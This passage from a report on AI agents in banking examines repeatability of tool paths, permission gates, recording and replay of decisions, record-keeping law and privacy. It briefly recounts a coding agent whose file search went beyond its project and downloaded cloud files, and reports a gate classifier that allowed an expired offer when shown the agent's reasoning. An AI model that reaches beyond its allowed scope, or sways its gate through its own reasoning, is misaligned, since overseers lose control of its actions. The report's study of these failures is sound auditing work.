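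That match did not always hold in *DFAH-Bench*, which uses two invented workflows, one with 50 compliance alerts and the other with 50 data faults. Khatchadourian first analysed 4,157 older runs, whose logs contained tool names but not arguments. Khatchadourian then ran two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 23 July 2026 and kept full records. The table gives results for six of the ten configurations.

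| Configuration | Runs per case | Decision agreement | Ordered tools | Tools, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, local | 8 | 100% | 100% | Not recorded |
| GPT-OSS 20B, local | 8 | 98.0% | 97.9% | Not recorded |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 93.7% | 88.7% | Not recorded |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 94.3% | 73.3% | Not recorded |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

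Repeated runs of the two newest models agreed on about 95% of decisions and about half of full paths. The path figure understates how much the paths varied, because the lowest possible score with three runs is 33%, not zero. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 45%, which means all three runs took different paths in at least 65% of cases, weighting the two workflows equally. For GPT-5.6 Terra, all three differed in at least 45% of cases. In about two-thirds of the cases with three identical decisions, the order or choice of tools changed between runs.

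The local models look far steadier, but they ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, while the July runs used the providers' default sampling settings. The number of runs does not explain the difference, because the gap between decisions and paths stayed close to zero when Khatchadourian drew three of the eight local runs at random. The models, their sampling settings, or both could explain the steadier results, so the experiment doesn't show that a bank would get steadier paths by choosing a smaller model.

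Averages can also hide instability. For GPT-OSS 20B, path agreement was one point higher than decision agreement on compliance alerts and 1.2 points lower on data faults, so the average gap was only 0.1 points. Path agreement can exceed decision agreement because an agent may gather the same evidence twice and judge it differently. A validator might find such a changed judgment more worrying than a changed path, and would see it only in the results for individual cases.

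### The same tools, different evidence

In case DQ-003, one of the data faults, the agent called the same tools in different runs but with different arguments, and so retrieved different evidence. A comparison of tool names alone would have counted those runs as matching.

The third run of the lending agent has the same problem. Suppose the applicant's account was badly overdrawn eight months ago and has been in order since. If the agent requests 12 months of statements, they will show the overdraft, but if it requests only three, they won't.

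1. On the decision, runs 1 and 3 match, because the applicant's other debts are high enough for a refusal either way.
2. On the ordered tools, they also match: a credit report, then bank statements.
3. On the arguments, they differ: 12 months against three.
4. On the results, they differ by nine months of transactions, including the overdraft.

For an applicant with the same bank account but few debts, the 12-month request might lead to a refusal and the three-month request to an approval. The first applicant's case had the same instability, but the heavy debts hid it. A validator who compares arguments can find the instability before it affects a decision, and the bank can remedy it simply by setting a fixed period in the program.

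Khatchadourian began the work after a similar incident with a coding agent. The agent's file search went beyond its own project and downloaded files stored in the cloud, which set off a security alert. A search confined to the project would have had the same tool name and number of calls.

Comparing only results is more lenient than comparing calls, because two different calls can return the same data. In the July runs, agreement on results was 54.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 56.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the variation in calls therefore also changed what the agent read, although some of the extra material may have been irrelevant to the decision.

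A third workflow gave the agent no choice about which evidence to use. Two local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, each reconciled 50 invented pairs of financial records eight times. Every case required the same four lookups: the internal record, the external record, the policy and the difference between the amounts. Of the 100 groups of runs, 99 had complete records, and in all 99 the workflow repeated exactly.

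The experiment is weak evidence that a bank should fix the lookups in its program and leave only the judgement to the model. Qwen 3.5 had also repeated itself perfectly on the two workflows where it could choose its tools, so its perfect score here cannot be due to the fixed lookups alone. A test with one of the hosted models, whose paths varied a lot, would have been more informative. Fixing the lookups is still probably good advice for lending, where the bank knows in advance that it needs a credit report and proof of income.

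### Disclosed defects

Khatchadourian discloses an unusual number of faults in this research, and some affect the results. The most serious was in the program that extracted the decision from the agent's answer. If it could not find one, it could fill in the last label on the task's list without recording that it had done so, and two unreadable answers would then count as agreement.

The logs do not show how often this happened. Khatchadourian calculated that Gemini 2.0 Flash's five-point gap would disappear if the program had substituted 16 of its 300 decisions, or 5.3%, in the least favourable way. In the older data, Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" in 49 of the 50 data-fault cases. The model may have chosen that label itself, but substitution could have produced the same pattern, because "quarantine" is the last of the three labels in the paper's list. The program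 for the July runs rejected unreadable answers instead.

Other faults concern the configurations Khatchadourian tested. The older logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the program had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. The logs also misidentified Claude Opus 4 as Claude Opus 4.5. After seeing the data, Khatchadourian excluded two configurations that never called a tool. Including them would lower the share of unanimous cases with changed paths from 19.5% to 15.4%.

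The July runs were cleaner, but ten of the 600 lacked a required part of the record. Each belonged to a different case, and the rules set beforehand excluded all three runs of any case with an incomplete run. That left 44 data-fault cases for Claude Sonnet 5, one fewer than the planned minimum. The full records of these runs are not public, so outsiders can check the summary figures but can't recompute them from the original calls.

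*Replayable Financial Agents* reported more than 4,700 runs on three tasks, one of which was checking trades against portfolio limits. Khatchadourian left the portfolio task out of *DFAH-Bench* after finding that its stated totals, the tools' arithmetic and several of the reference explanations contradicted one another. The earlier paper's main finding, that repeatability and accuracy had no detectable link (r = −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.31), rests on 21 configurations. These appear to be seven models, each run on all three tasks, so the faulty task may have affected the result. The interval is also wide enough to allow a moderate link in either direction. The paper's figures for how agents would behave after a restart or with faulty data were projected from pilot runs rather than measured.

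*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of trading agents, from November, still cites the 4,700 runs and all three tasks. It also restates the finding that small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, while leading models were 50% to 96% repeatable. A bank should be wary of choosing a model based on this supposed trade-off, because the figures appear to include the portfolio task and the small Qwen model's 70% accuracy on data faults is well above the quoted accuracy range.

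### Agents outside finance

Other researchers have found similar variation in agents that do different work. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents answered 165 research questions that required web browsing and other tools, and handled 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. The original airline set had 50 requests, but earlier work had found errors in 24.

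Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and models released over two years had brought only small gains in overall reliability. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

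*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting. The tools always returned the same output for the same input. The sampling temperature was 1, so differences between runs could reflect random sampling as well as any numerical effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools called and 0.69 for their arguments. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

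The agents were less consistent on vague requests. Argument similarity was 0.72 for clear tasks and 0.52 for requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". A bank could easily apply this by replacing an instruction such as "check the applicant's income" with "retrieve 12 months of statements and average the salary payments". However, the experiment compared different tasks rather than different wordings of the same task, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

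Both studies measure how similar two sequences are using an edit distance, which is the number of tool names one must add, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. If an agent makes five calls in one run and omits one of them in the next, the distance is one fifth and the similarity is 80%, even if the omitted call is the sanctions check. In the lending example, swapping the order of the credit report and the bank statements is harmless, but it takes two replacements in a sequence of two, so the similarity is zero. These scores are better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether a particular run was acceptable.

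### When a changed path matters

In these studies, agents were wrong more often when their paths varied between runs. Yagubyan found that agents completed 90% of tasks correctly when their tool sequences were stable and 61% when they were not. In Mehta's experiment, accuracy on research questions was 82% to 87% when an agent used at most two different sequences in ten runs, and 41% to 65% when it used four or more.

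Some of this gap is due to difficulty, since a hard question can cause both unstable paths and wrong answers. When Mehta looked only at questions that most models found easy, the gap shrank to between 7 and 17 points for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An unstable path is a reason to examine a case, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

The evidence on arguments is less settled. Yagubyan found no significant relation between varying arguments and failure, and calls such variation benign. It often is. For example, searches for "Alice" and "alice" return the same contact. But the test for success checked only the main arguments and looked for expected patterns in the answer, and failing to detect a relation over 19 tasks doesn't prove that none exists. In lending, an argument may identify the applicant, set the period of the bank statements or choose the version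 of the credit policy, so a bank can't assume that differences in arguments are harmless.

The order of an agent's tool calls matters less than which evidence it gathers, at least for tools that only read data. Khatchadourian recalculated the gap between decision and path agreement while ignoring the order of the calls. The gap fell from 21.0 points to 13.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 5.0 to 3.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the gap therefore came from agents making different calls or repeating calls a different number of times. Order does matter when a tool changes something. An agent that sends a refusal letter before checking the applicant's identity makes the same calls as one that checks first, but the result is very different.

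Identical paths aren't always desirable either, because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that explores several routes may cope better when one is blocked. If a credit bureau is offline, for example, a good lending agent should try another source. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving path consistency out of the overall score where flexibility is useful. They also argue that reliability requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy, because with less autonomous agents, a person who reviews each output can catch an inconsistent one.

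For a lender, it seems best to begin with the evidence its policy requires. The validator can list the necessary checks and their essential arguments, then measure how often a run includes all of them. Variation in optional steps needs much less attention. Khatchadourian proposes sorting changed paths into documented harmless variation, possible control failures and unresolved cases. Someone who knows the task has to do the sorting, and nobody has yet tested how long this would take. The comparison also relies on complete records, because a call missing from every log cannot show up as a difference.

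Yagubyan suggests a less demanding test, which compares only the first two tool calls with those of a reference run. These two steps contained 60% of the points where runs first diverged. The test would miss the other 40%, and a lending agent may leave an important check until late in the process. The finding is more useful for diagnosing why runs differ. Mehta also found that runs of Llama 3.1 70B often diverged at the second step, so a bank that wants more consistent runs should look first at the agent's first steps.

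### Using disagreement to refer cases

Mehta compared two ways to handle disagreement between runs. Taking a majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the four models.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three runs agreed | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
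| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

At these rates, a lender that sent every disagreement to an underwriter would refer between 35% and 46% of applications. The share would probably be lower for loan decisions, which have only a few possible outcomes and so should agree more often than free-form answers. Referring disagreements also wouldn't catch errors that the agent repeats. Claude followed at most two paths over ten runs on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. A more consistent model can therefore give a lender fewer warnings per mistake.

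Asking a model how confident it is does not seem to be a good substitute for comparing repeated runs. Mehta measured how often each method ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one. Disagreement between runs scored 0.65 to 0.74, and the models' own ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' confidence matches their average success rate more closely than older models' did, but on the research questions it had become no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

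### Permission checks in a simulated bank

An agent may also repeat an action it had no grounds to take. Khatchadourian gives the example of a banking assistant that knows when a referral offer expires but does not know today's date. It can offer the referral in every run without knowing whether the offer has expired.

One remedy is a gate, a second program that judges each proposed action before the agent can carry it out. Khatchadourian tested two gates in τ-Knowledge, a simulated bank with customer accounts and 698 policy documents. The agent, which used DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, attempted 90 tasks three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the program checked only that a proposed action had the right form. In the second, the same language model also judged whether the evidence supported the action. In the third, a commercial classifier called Jev made that judgement, choosing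 among "allow", "block" and "review". After a denial, the agent could propose up to two more actions.

Without a gate, the agent completed 121 of the 260 attempts with a known outcome, or 47%. It completed 31% with the language model as gate and 27% with the classifier. The missing outcomes could not change this order. Nobody independently labelled which actions were permissible, so the drop may include actions that the gates were right to stop. Of the 916 proposals due to go to the language model, 259 came with more text than the program's size limit allowed and never reached the model, so part of the drop was unrelated to its judgement.

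For a separate test with known answers, Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations in groups of three. The situations in each group were identical except for one piece of evidence. The rules permitted the action in one version and forbade it in another. In the third, the evidence was missing, so the correct verdict was "review". Each gate judged every situation three times.

| Result | Language model | Classifier |
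|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated verdicts | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rules | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with a wrong verdict all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Permitted actions blocked | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |
| Actions allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Forbidden actions allowed | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |

The classifier was more repeatable than the other gate but much less accurate, so a bank that compared the two only by repeated runs would have chosen the classifier. The rules and situations were invented, so the error rates do not carry over to real customers, but ranking gates by repeatability would again reverse their ranking by accuracy wherever a gate makes its mistakes consistently.

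Khatchadourian then took two moments from a single referral task and ran each gate ten times on variants of them. When the current date was missing, the classifier allowed the referral in all 40 requests. When the input showed that the offer had expired, the classifier still allowed 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's written reasoning, but only 1 of 20 that did not. Removing the reasoning also made the input shorter, and this was one task chosen for closer study, so the cause is uncertain. A validator can run the same comparison on a lending agent's gate by submitting each proposed approval with and without the agent's argument for it.

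## Recording a decision and replaying it

Repeated runs show how an agent tends to behave, but a customer who complains about a refusal is asking about one run. Suppose a lending agent refuses an applicant in March and she complains in September. By then her credit file has changed, and the supplier may have withdrawn the language model. The bank can still investigate, but it has to rely on what it stored in March.

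### Three meanings of "replay"

A reviewer who asks the bank to "replay" the refusal could want any of three things.

| Activity | What runs again | What it can answer about the March refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Nothing | What information did the agent have, what did it do, and what did it decide? |
| Recorded replay | The bank's program, with stored model and tool responses | Do those responses still lead to a refusal, and would they if the bank corrected its program? |
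| Fresh rerun | The program and the model, with live or frozen tools | What does the agent decide now, and how often? |

Recorded replay does not measure how reliable the model is. If the refusal was a mistake that the model makes once in a thousand runs, recorded replay will reproduce it every time, because it reads the model's answer from storage. Running the model again can show that the mistake was unusual. But an approval from a rerun in September is not evidence that the record of the March decision is wrong.

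Feature names are a poor guide to which of these a product does. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper about a recorder for agents, lists five replay modes. The "mocked" mode is recorded replay. The "exact" mode runs nothing and only reports whether the original run had a fixed software environment and a seed on every model call. The "semantic" mode compares the wording of responses, not their meaning. An earlier paper on the same recorder, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), notes that other developers use "replay" for sending stored inputs to a live model, which may answer differently. A validator should therefore ask a vendor which parts run again.

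### Does the law require identical reruns?

Khatchadourian and Franco justify their measure of output drift with the sentence "Regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs." If this were true, banks could hardly use ordinary hosted models for lending.

They quote the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on "consistent and traceable decision-making", and the US derivatives regulator on "proper documentation of AI system outcomes". Neither phrase requires a bank to be able to reproduce a decision, since it can trace and document one without doing so. "Consistent" comes closest to their claim, but a lender can treat similar customers consistently without producing identical text. Their own tests also let figures differ by up to 5%.

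Binding rules on record-keeping are a better test of the claim. For US lenders, the main one is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep the application, any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application, the notice of its decision and the statement of reasons. For a lending agent, this plainly includes the credit report and bank statements that the agent fetched. It may also include notes that the agent wrote in one step and relied on in another.

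For consumer credit, a lender must keep the records for 25 months after it notifies the applicant. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep them until the matter ends. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, lists three main areas that the CFPB's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B address, and record retention is not one of them.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.12*, allows a lender with a computerised system to store data instead of a paper copy of a document, such as a refusal notice, if it can "regenerate all pertinent information in a timely manner". It does not require the lender to make the decision again. Rerunning an agent would be a bad way to regenerate a notice, because the new notice might give different reasons from the one the applicant received.

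The commentary also lets a lender keep only the information it entered into its system, if the system decides "mechanically" from that information alone. This suits a scorecard, whose inputs determine the score. An agent that chooses what to look up does not seem to qualify, and a bank that kept only the application form could not show what the agent had read.

Regulation B can also apply to a validator's own work. A self-test is a study that a lender designs to check its compliance with the Act and that produces information its loan files do not contain. The regulation requires the lender to keep records of the method, the results and any corrective action for 25 months. A validator who sent the agent pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity would probably be running a self-test.

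SEC Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires brokers to keep some records for six years and others, including business communications, for three. Their electronic systems must either store records in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail. According to an SEC guide, the audit trail must make it possible to recreate an original record after someone has modified or deleted it. The rule covers recovering a stored document, not rerunning the original computation.

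One provision of Rule 17a-4 does resemble a rerun requirement, though it doesn't require an identical report. A broker must either keep its reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months or be able to produce them promptly on request. If the broker didn't keep a report and can no longer reproduce it in its original format because its computer system has changed, it may run the historical data through the current system and attach an explanation of each relevant change. If the current system can't reproduce the report in any format, the broker must supply the parameters it used at the time.

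The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to log events automatically. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article does not list prompts or model responses among the things to log. Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the firm using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

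| Text | What a firm must keep | For how long | Identical rerun required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Application, information used, decision notice and reasons | 25 months after notice | No |
| Regulation B, business credit | The same | 12 months; at least 60 days for businesses with revenue above $1 million, or 12 months if the applicant asks in time | No |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Specified business records and communications | Mostly three or six years | No; reports on unusual activity may change if the broker explains why |
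| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatically generated event logs | At least six months | No |

Khatchadourian and Franco's sentence therefore overstates the law. These texts require banks to keep evidence of decisions already made, and a bank can do that with a hosted model whose outputs vary. A supervisor could still ask for a rerun in a particular examination, and a bank may adopt identical output as its own standard. Lenders have separate duties to explain refusals.

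### What to record

Ren and colleagues found that no study of trading agents in their survey recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Of the ten kinds of evidence they list, the studies recorded the agent's own reasoning and confidence most often, and replays on identical inputs least often. Records from outside the firm, such as a broker's statement, were also rare. Yet they rank the agent's own account as the weakest evidence and outside confirmation as the strongest.

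*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records an agent at its "boundaries", the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. The software saves the input and output at each boundary, along with details such as the model version and sampling settings. For the lending agent, a record that supports recorded replay would contain roughly the following.

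| Point in the run | What to store |
|---|---|
| Start | The application as received, the program version, the instructions and the date given to the agent |
| Each model call | The exact text and settings sent, the tool definitions, the model version and the full response |
| Each tool call | The tool's name, its arguments, and the full result or error |
| Each document search | The passages returned, their order and the version of each document |
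| Choices made by the program | Retries, timeouts and the order in which simultaneous results arrived |
| End | The decision, the notice, and the check or person that approved it |

The last row follows Mandl and colleagues, who suggest that each run's record include the result of the check that allowed the output to take effect. Without that result, a bank may know what the agent proposed but not why the bank accepted it.

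*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, sets out when such a replay is faithful. The task, code and configuration must be the same as in the original run. The program must behave deterministically once it has the stored responses, though the model itself need not be deterministic. The record must include every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. Before returning a stored response, the software must check that it belongs to the current request.

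The date is easy to overlook when recording a decision. If the program reads it directly from the computer's clock, a September replay of the March application could reach a different decision even if every model response matched the record.

Recording takes little time. Chronicle added about 23 microseconds to each call, and there was no detectable slowdown between 50 calls to a small local model without recording and 50 with it. Each crossing took at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage in these tests, but a real loan file with a year of bank statements would need far more.

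### Matching requests with stored responses

During recorded replay, the program makes its usual requests and the replay software answers them from the record. The software must match each request to its stored response, which becomes difficult when the program has changed or has made the same request twice.

Suppose that in March the agent asked an employment service about the applicant twice. The service first returned "pending" and then "confirmed".

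| How the software matches | Two identical requests | A request whose wording has changed |
|---|---|---|
| By name and position | Returns "pending", then "confirmed" | May return the old response to a new question |
| By content alone | May return the same response both times | Finds no match |
| By position and content | Returns "pending", then "confirmed" | Finds no match |

Chronicle matches calls to stored responses by name and position, so the second call to a tool receives the second stored response. It stops if the program calls a stored step more or fewer times than before, but it can miss a change in the order of different steps. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) matches by content, using a hash (a short code computed from the whole request). *Repair or Resample?* checks both position and content, which is the best choice for an audit because it is the least likely to return a response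 that was stored for a different request.

Exact matching can be too strict, since many requests contain a new identifier or timestamp each time. Replay software therefore often removes such details before comparing requests. This is safe only if the details had no effect on the response, and a difference that looks irrelevant to an engineer may still affect a model. Khatchadourian tested the simulated bank's two gates, the language model and the classifier, on inputs that differed only in the layout of the data. Beyond the usual variation between repeats, the new layout changed the classifier's verdicts more often than the language model's, by about eight percentage points.

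*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that records an agent's network traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and outside services. Developers do not have to change the agent's code. During replay, agrepl blocks all outbound traffic, matches requests to stored responses, and classifies differences in the technical headers as meaningful or noise. All 250 replays across five workloads reproduced the record, and the median step took 98.3% less time because the agent did not have to wait for a model or service.

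Taiwrash's web page for the tool, *agrepl*, describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". That is true of the model, although the agent's program runs again. The perfect score is good evidence that the lookup works, but not of how often the model would give the same output again. Software that sends requests to a live model has to measure that. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for example, reports how often the agent's actions match the original ones. It found that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replayed exactly.

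### Replaying a decision with changed code

A bank that finds a fault in its program can use the March record to test the correction. But the corrected program may make a request that has no stored response. For example, if the old version asked for three months of bank statements and the new one asks for 12, the record does not contain the other nine months.

When the agent makes a call that has no stored response, the replay software can stop with an error, call the live service, or answer from a frozen copy of the data. Stopping is the safest choice when someone is examining the original decision. A live call would mix September data into a March application and could leave a new enquiry on the applicant's credit file. A frozen copy of the March data would work well for testing the new version, if the bank kept one. Khatchadourian recommends setting an explicit rule for unmatched calls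 in advance, because stored responses are not enough once the agent makes different calls.

Tools that act on the world need more care. When every response comes from storage, the tool that sends refusal letters never runs, so the applicant does not receive a second letter. To test new code inside that tool, the bank has to run it, and should do so in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that cannot reach customers. A call that the developers forgot to mark for recording also runs live. Blocking network access, as agrepl does, guards against this mistake for tools that act over the network. If a simulated tool can change its own data, the tester should reset those data between attempts.

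Chawla and Koul test new code with a method they call cut-point replay, which takes some steps from the record and runs the others live. In one of their six invented incidents, a user requested a trade of about $1,000, but the agent's order tool treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. To test a correction, Chronicle returns the model's original response from storage and runs the order tool live. The faulty tool makes the sale again, while a tool with a spending limit blocks it.

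In all six incidents, the cut-point tests failed on the faulty code and passed on both the corrected code and a harmless edit to it. Tests that replayed every step from storage failed on all three versions, because they returned the stored result of the unsafe action regardless of the tool's new code. A validator therefore can't use a full recorded replay to check whether a new control inside a tool works.

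The paper also describes 192 small changes made to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 31 changed only details such as a status label, which the tests ignored on purpose. No test based on these recordings could have caught the remaining 110, because each recording contained only one input and those changes did not affect the result for it. A lender that tests a debt limit of 40% would therefore need recorded or invented cases just below, at and above 40%, as well as the one that caused the complaint.

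These tests show that the method works, but only on simple cases. The models were simulated, each incident had three steps, and the authors wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together. Chronicle also cannot yet record tools that run at the same time, or reproduce an error that a stored step returned. A lending agent that requests a credit report and an employment check together, and sometimes waits too long for one of them, would hit both limits.

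New instructions to the model are harder to test by replaying a recorded session than new code is. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* shows a developer running 100 versions of an agent against one recorded session to save money. This can reveal whether each version handles the stored responses, but not how the model would respond to new instructions. Docker advises developers to delete the recording and make a new one when the instructions change significantly. A bank that rewrites its agent's credit instructions therefore needs to run the model again instead of replaying its old responses.

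### Reusing only the work that has not changed

Recorded replay treats a run as finished, but applications change while a bank is considering them. If an applicant sends a new payslip, the agent has to reassess her income but has no reason to rewrite its assessment of her credit history.

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose dividing the work into steps that declare which earlier results they use. They call this execution lineage. Each step $v$ has an identity

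$$k_v = h\big(\sigma_v,\; x_v,\; \{k_u : u \in \mathrm{pred}(v)\}\big),$$

where $h$ is a hash function, $\sigma_v$ is the step's specification, $x_v$ is a hash of its inputs, and the $k_u$ are the identities of the steps it depends on. If the identity is unchanged, the software reuses the stored result. If it has changed, the software runs the step again, along with every step that depends on it. The new payslip would change the identities of the income assessment and the final memo, but not that of the credit history.

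Rosen and Rosen used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a policy memo about remote healthcare to compare this with asking a model to update a finished document. In one test, they changed material on staff recruitment that had no bearing on the memo. Their system left the memo untouched in all three runs. With the ordinary method, the model rewrote the memo every time and added recruitment material in two of three runs, or in all three when it also received a description of the change.

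Another test added a budget constraint to the memo's criteria. Every method included the constraint in the final memo, but only the paper's method kept the memo fully consistent with the intermediate documents. That method took 74 seconds, while the two versions of the ordinary method took 39 and 31.

With only three runs per condition, these results are more a demonstration than a measurement. Only their system received a map of which documents depended on which, so it was bound to leave the memo unchanged in the first test. The design is still attractive for lending because it gives a reviewer a definite reason why the bank kept or replaced each part of a file. Its weakness is that a step can use an input it did not declare. For example, if the income assessment reads today's date without declaring it, its identity will stay the same when its answer should change.

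### When the record leaves out a call

All of this assumes that the record is complete. Khatchadourian tested what happens when it is incomplete, using eight invented cases in which an agent reconciled two sums of money. Two small local models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, ran each case three times, for 48 runs in total. In four of the cases, the agent had to fetch a ledger value, a statement value and the permitted difference from three tools. In the other four, the prompt contained all three numbers, so the agent needed no tools.

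Repeated runs produced the same decision and full path every time. Khatchadourian then removed either the first tool call or all the calls from copies of the records and ran several checks on the altered copies.

| Version of the record | Agreement on full paths | Omissions found by checking for required tools | Omissions found by comparing with the dispatch record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | None to find | None to find |
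| First call removed | 100% | 24 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| All calls removed | 100% | 24 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Agreement stayed perfect because the same calls were missing from every run of a case. A format check also accepted every version, since an empty list of calls is a valid list. A check for required tools worked only in cases where the tools were necessary. Only one check caught every omission. It compared the agent's record with a separate dispatch record, which the program that ran the tools wrote as each call finished, and it raised no false alarms on the unchanged records.

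Khatchadourian removed the calls deliberately, so the test does not measure how often real records have gaps. Both records also came from the same process, so a fault that affected both could go unnoticed. A lender can do a better check by comparing its logs with the records of the credit bureau, which keeps its own list of enquiries and probably invoices for them. If the bureau billed the lender for 1,000 reports and the agent's logs contain 990, ten calls are missing from the logs, and agreement between runs would not have revealed them.

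### Response caches

A bank could also use stored responses for live decisions. A response cache returns an earlier output when an identical request arrives, so an applicant who resubmits an unchanged application gets the same answer. This also stops a loan officer from resubmitting the same application until the agent approves it.

The cache makes the first answer permanent, whether or not it was good. If an agent would approve an applicant in 90% of runs, there is a 10% chance that the first run refuses her and every later identical request returns that refusal. Another applicant with the same finances has a different name, so his request does not match hers and the agent decides his case afresh. The cache therefore makes each applicant's decision repeatable, but the two applicants will still receive different decisions as often as they would without it.

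Under exact matching, correcting a misspelt street name makes a request new. Looser matching, which accepts similar requests, might give one applicant a decision based on another's file. Rosen and Rosen argue that software should reuse a result only when it can prove that the inputs are equivalent, which is the right rule for credit decisions.

A cache can also apply an old policy. Suppose a bank lowers its maximum ratio of debt payments to income from 45% to 40% on 1 June. If the cache identifies requests only by the applicant's details, a person with a ratio of 43% whom the agent approved in May will get the same approval in June. *The Log is the Agent* includes the instructions, messages, model identifier, tool definitions and required output format in its hash, so changing a policy written into the instructions would cause a new run. But it identifies tool responses only by the tool's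 name and arguments. If the agent fetches the policy with a tool, an identical request in June would return the May version, which is correct only for replaying a May decision.

The main danger for a validator is that a cache, like a fixed seed, hides variation. A request with a new seed may still return the stored response, because *The Log is the Agent* does not list the seed or the temperature among the parts of a request that go into its hash. Khatchadourian could not confirm that all the repeated verdicts from the two gates were fresh, so the gates may be less repeatable than their agreement rates suggest. A validator should turn off every response cache to measure how much the agent varies, then test the system again with the cache on, as customers will encounter it. The bank's log should show which responses came from a cache.

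### Full records and privacy

The records that make a decision easy to reconstruct also contain a lot of personal information about the applicant. A year of bank statements can reveal her illnesses, her donations and who she lives with. Because each model call usually includes the text of earlier steps, a log of ten calls may contain the same statements ten times.

Chronicle removes secrets and personal details before it writes a record, and keeps the structure that its tests need. This works well for engineers who want to check that a spending limit blocks a trade. The redacted record can't be the lender's only copy, because Regulation B requires the lender to keep the information it used to evaluate the application. The lender therefore needs a complete record with tightly restricted access and a separate, redacted version for testing.

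The redacted version used for testing needs as much care as the complete record. Chawla and Koul suggest that teams save recorded incidents alongside their code so that automatic tests can use them. Code repositories usually keep every past version of a file, so a name that slips through redaction is hard to delete later. agrepl lets a developer share a recorded run with colleagues through an online identifier, which is convenient but risks exposing personal data if the run involves a real customer.

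Replacing sensitive values with hashes offers less protection than it seems to. A hash lets a reviewer confirm that a stored value has not changed without displaying it. But there are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, and a computer can quickly hash all of them and look for a match. A hash also doesn't show a reviewer what the agent read.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to hold only the personal data they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. People can ask a firm to erase their data, except data the firm must keep by law. This exception would cover a lender's required file on a refusal, but probably not an extra copy in a developer's test collection. Storage that nobody can overwrite makes deletion difficult, so a firm that uses it should decide what belongs there before recording anything.

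Regulation B lets a lender keep some information that it must not use in its decision, such as information a credit bureau supplied without being asked. A human underwriter can disregard this information when it is in the file. If it is in the agent's prompt, the bank will find it hard to show that the model disregarded it, and a complete log will prove that the model received it. The bank should remove such information before the model call. If the bank removed it only from the log, the model would still receive it and the record would be false.

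A bank can encrypt each applicant's record with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable, including the backups. The bank can then no longer replay that decision. If the case exposed a fault that the bank should still test for in future versions of the agent, it can invent an applicant with the same relevant features and keep that record indefinitely.

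## Giving reasons for a decision

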